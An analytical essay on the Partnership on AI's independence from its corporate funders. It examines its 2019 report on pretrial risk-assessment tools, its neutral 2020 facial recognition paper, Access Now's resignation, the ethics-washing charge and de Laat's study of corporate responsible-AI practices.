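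In 2018 California passed a law, S.B. 10, that would abolish cash bail and make courts use risk-assessment tools. The law also told the state's Judicial Council, which sets rules for the courts, to address bias in the tools. Supporters hoped that fewer people would be jailed unnecessarily. Opponents replied that the tools are built on arrest records, and arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to stop.

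Most of what is known about PAI's part in this dispute comes from Rodrigo Ochigame's December 2019 article in The Intercept, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*. During the dispute, Ochigame was a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI Partner.

In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic Partners to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation," they wrote. PAI's founders had said in 2016 that they did not intend to lobby. Ochigame accepted that the statement might not legally count as lobbying, but thought PAI was clearly trying to influence legislation.

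Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools outright, and they thought PAI's draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. They feared such a statement would make the tools respectable. One colleague wrote that PAI's association with the ACLU and MIT served to legitimise its work, and added, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

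PAI's staff responded to the criticism by noting in the final version that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession", because a judge could still use the score at a hearing.

The group urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to leave PAI publicly and help form a rival alliance. Ito kept the lab in PAI, but complained privately to a hedge-fund manager that "they water down stuff we try to say". His complaint supports Ochigame's account, although he had heard about the draft from the same researchers.

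Ochigame was a party to this dispute and had volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison-abolition group in the coalition campaigning against the tools. The quoted emails are good evidence of what the Media Lab group thought at the time, but they include little of the PAI staff's reasoning.

### What PAI published in April 2019

PAI published its findings on 26 April 2019. Its press release for the report, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), contains the sentence about individual hearings almost word for word. Ochigame's "final version" was therefore probably the report itself or a text very close to it.

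PAI was much more critical of the tools than that one sentence suggests. It wrote that an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it had consulted thought existing tools were not ready for decisions to incarcerate people. Its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* set out ten minimum requirements, including that outside researchers should be able to examine a tool's design and training data and that defendants should be able to challenge their scores. PAI did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten.

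VentureBeat later slightly overstated the report's position by describing it as a call to suspend the tools. PAI offered two options. Courts could stop using the tools in decisions to detain people until someone had shown that the problems were solved, or governments could try to improve the tools. But PAI also asked them to address the ten requirements "before further use". Since no tool met the requirements, a court that followed this advice in 2019 would have had to stop using the tools, at least for a while.

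The softer wording still mattered to people who agreed with the Media Lab group that no technical adjustment would make the tools fair. "Not yet" implies that developers could return with an acceptable tool.

PAI did include some of the critics' arguments. It acknowledged that its members disagreed about whether better tools could ever justify detaining someone without an individual hearing. It also advised legislatures to compare the tools with other possible reforms, not just with cash bail. A tool might work better than cash bail but still be a worse choice than another reform, such as helping defendants travel to court.

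Upturn, one of the five advocacy groups that had joined in May 2017, was visibly involved in this. Its analyst Logan Koepke said in the press release that Upturn knew of no American jurisdiction close to meeting the requirements. PAI also cited objections that Upturn and others had sent to California in December 2018. These are the best evidence that a member added in the expansion influenced one of PAI's positions.

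However, it is impossible to tell how much Upturn changed. Between 30 and 40 Partners suggested or wrote parts of the report, and PAI researcher Alice Xiang declined to tell VentureBeat which ones. PAI's director of research, Peter Eckersley, also worked on it. On a personal web page with the same title as the report, he recalled that the group had agreed on the requirements but not on whether using such tools could ever be appropriate.

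### Did non-profits have any power?

Carol Rose of the ACLU sat on PAI's board and could vote on its strategy and on who could join, so the claim that no non-profit had any power in PAI was not literally true.

That vote was of little use in a dispute over a draft, because PAI's directors do not decide what its reports conclude. The Media Lab had no known director on PAI's board. Its researchers could send comments, but PAI's staff decided what to do with them.

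The claim goes too far, even as a complaint about drafting, because PAI changed the text after the group objected. The group could not turn a statement about fixing the tools into one that rejected them, but that does not show that companies were in control, because other Partners thought the tools could improve on biased judges.

The ACLU, at least, seems to have considered a seat worthwhile. The Partnership on AI appointed another ACLU leader to its board in 2024, and both the ACLU and the Media Lab were still Partners in 2025.

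### A position that cost the companies little

According to Ochigame, PAI could criticise pretrial tools because none of its major companies sold them. The market was small and the technology controversial. Xiang told VentureBeat that PAI chose the subject because these tools affect people's liberty and governments use them. Both explanations can be true, but Ochigame's point makes the report limited evidence about PAI's independence, since companies have no commercial reason to resist criticism of products they do not make.

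Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind a pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment, welcomed the report within days. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), it agreed with PAI's list of principles and noted that it had already published the tool's formula. It presumably did not read the report as a demand to give up the tool.

### Facial recognition

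Facial recognition was a harder test and raised the kind of conflict Romano had asked about. Two PAI Partners, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while three others, the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF, had led or supported efforts to ban it, as VentureBeat (2020) reported.

PAI held a series of workshops on facial recognition from September 2019 and published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* in February 2020. The paper explains two uses of the technology. In verification, the software compares a face with one stored face, for example to decide whether to let an employee into a secure area. In identification, it compares a face with many stored faces, as when police look for a suspect.

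In both cases the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and people choose how high a score must be to count as a possible match. A lower threshold produces more false matches, while a higher one misses more real matches. PAI warned that a high score does not mean the software is probably right, and that scores from Microsoft's and Amazon's systems are not comparable.

A legislator could learn a lot from this, and PAI added a list of questions to ask about any system. But PAI said recommendations about the technology's use were "out of the scope" of the paper. In one footnote, it cited statements on regulation from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Amazon alongside a letter from an ACLU coalition calling for a federal moratorium, without choosing between them.

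PAI's definition of facial recognition also excluded software that guesses someone's gender, race or emotional state from their face, because such software is not meant to identify the person. That is a reasonable technical distinction, and PAI did discuss the problems with such software. But a legislator who copied the definition into a ban would leave that software legal.

In 2019 Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that PAI chose projects by asking what it could contribute that no other institution could. She later told the publication that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and would not always be "in the best position to take a stance". This policy is sensible for a small organisation but less convincing for facial recognition, because few other groups had both the main sellers of the technology and their leading critics as members.

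Disagreement among the Partners does not fully explain PAI's silence either. The Partners also disagreed about whether pretrial tools could ever be acceptable, but PAI still published minimum requirements and told courts that they could stop using the tools. It could have done the same for police use of facial recognition. The obvious difference is that PAI's funders sold facial recognition, although there is no direct evidence that any of them asked PAI to stay neutral.

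The companies themselves took sides. In March 2020, a month after PAI's paper came out, Washington State passed a facial recognition law with requirements much like those Microsoft had proposed in 2018. According to *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021), the senator who wrote the bill also worked for Microsoft. PAI's restraint left lobbying to Partners that had the money to do it on their own, and to advocates such as the ACLU.

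The advocates had more success outside PAI. In mid-2020, during the protests over racial justice, Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition to the police, and IBM left the business. De Laat attributes these decisions mainly to years of pressure from groups like the ACLU and from individual AI researchers. PAI's workshops may have helped the advocates prepare, since Amnesty said the meetings had been "critical in furthering" its analysis of the technology.

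### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital-rights group, was already sceptical of voluntary ethics when it became a Partner in 2019. It wrote at the time that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and that governments also needed to enforce existing safeguards and create new binding ones. It hoped PAI would help create ways to hold people accountable for harm to human rights.

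Access Now at first supported PAI's work on facial recognition. In Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), the press release for the February paper, Access Now welcomed the effort to clear up misconceptions. It also called for "red lines", uses the law should ban altogether.

Eight months later it resigned. In its letter to PAI's leaders, Access Now gave several reasons:

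- Civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI.
- PAI had not changed the attitude of its member companies, or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.
- The Partners' views were so far apart that PAI's publications were of no use for Access Now's priorities.
- Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, while others preferred approaches based on ethics or on managing risk. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and accepted that PAI would not adopt its position.
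- More governments were becoming open to bans, so it wanted to spend its time where it could achieve more.

Access Now's complaints about civil society's role and the companies' behaviour are criticisms of how PAI worked, but they are hard to check because the letter gave no examples of either. Its other reasons have more to do with a mismatch between its aims and PAI's approach. A group that wants a ban will probably be frustrated in any organisation that seeks agreement with the companies selling the product, however fair that organisation is. Access Now also wrote that it had learned from its peers at PAI.

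Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that companies had already made "incremental choices" because of their involvement. As examples, she cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge and PAI's work on fairness and transparency, but she would not name the organisations involved in that work.

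Neither example answers the complaint very well. A contest to detect other people's fake videos did not require Facebook or Microsoft to give up any product, and nobody outside PAI could check the other example because the companies were unnamed. PAI's confidentiality may have made companies more willing to talk, but it also made it harder for PAI to defend itself.

Access Now was unusual in leaving publicly. Human Rights Watch and EFF are also missing from the Partnership's 2025 list of partners, but the Partnership has given no reasons in its reports.

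### The ethics-washing charge

Critics of technology companies often accuse them of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to look responsible without changing what they do. Ochigame argued more specifically in The Intercept that companies could accept voluntary principles, or mild laws that required technical adjustments, but opposed laws that would restrict or ban a profitable product. In this view, talk of "ethical AI" steered discussion towards the options companies could accept. If so, PAI could do honest and competent work and still serve the companies' interests.

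Even Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, apparently had doubts. Ochigame attended a meeting in January 2019 at which Suleyman and Ito discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both said their original intentions had been better. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Lyons had addressed the charge a few months before Ochigame's article appeared. She conceded to VentureBeat that people might see PAI as "a fig leaf for industry", and asked them to judge it by its work. She said that AI researchers, not the companies' communications departments, had founded PAI, and that companies could not veto work merely because it made them look bad.

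The pretrial report is consistent with what Lyons said, but the companies had little reason to veto it. A rule against vetoes also protects only the work that PAI chooses to do, so Amazon would have no need to veto a recommendation on facial recognition if PAI never drafted one. The companies' directors had a say in which subjects PAI took up, because the board approved its overall research and strategy. Staff could also have avoided the subject of facial recognition without being told to.

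Lyons also argued that companies would feel bound to follow standards they had helped write. If so, their behavior should reflect it.

### De Laat's study of 24 companies

Paul de Laat, of the University of Groningen, examined whether companies that had committed themselves to responsible AI were acting on that commitment. He started with existing lists of AI principles and kept only the 19 companies that built their own AI. He added five more, including Amazon, Apple and Facebook, because they belonged to PAI, whose Partners promise to try to uphold its tenets. He then searched the web in English for anything the 24 companies had published about putting their principles into practice.

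De Laat found that 14 of the 24 had taken no public steps to change how they governed AI, and half had produced no training materials or software tools for responsible AI. Eight had set up an ethics board or something similar. Google, Microsoft and IBM had done the most by far, including releasing free software that helps developers detect bias or explain a system's predictions. De Laat concluded that the charge of "mere" ethics washing did not fit those three. But he could not tell whether their new procedures had changed or stopped any product, because companies published their rules but not the results.

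These findings cannot show what difference PAI made, because joining PAI was one of the ways a company got into the sample and de Laat did not compare companies before and after they joined. His data do allow a rough comparison that he did not make. Of the 17 companies he counted as current or former Partners, seven had an ethics board or similar body, compared with one of the seven other companies. PAI membership may not explain this difference, since the Partners included Google, Microsoft and IBM, which had large research departments and faced a lot of public criticism anyway. The one other company with such a body was SAP, which had itself joined PAI in May 2017 and later left.

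However, De Laat found nothing published about implementation by seven of the companies. Five of those were current or former Partners, including Apple, which had a seat on PAI's board.

His findings about civil society are closer to Access Now's complaint. Apart from the facial recognition decisions of 2020, he found no case in which pressure from civil society or cooperation with it had led these companies to accept a standard or stop selling a product. Only two companies of any kind had signed the Toronto Declaration, a statement on human rights and AI drafted by Access Now and Amnesty.

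De Laat did not think that the companies' ethics work had delayed regulation. From 2018, several of the American companies began to support new laws. Most wanted rules for particular high-risk uses, and Microsoft and IBM opposed blanket bans. Ochigame had argued that companies would want this kind of regulation, so the two accounts are more compatible than their conclusions suggest.

### More recent evidence

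PAI would show its independence more clearly if it took a position that cost its funders sales or forced them to change a product. Its annual report for 2025 describes guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and work on jobs, trust and the effects of large AI models. The report does not mention PAI opposing anything its funders sell.

One would not expect an annual report that thanks funders to describe a quarrel with them. Guidance on agents could be expensive for a company to follow, but following it is voluntary. PAI gave much blunter advice in its 2019 report on pretrial tools, where it told courts that they could stop using such tools, and PAI's main funders did not sell them.
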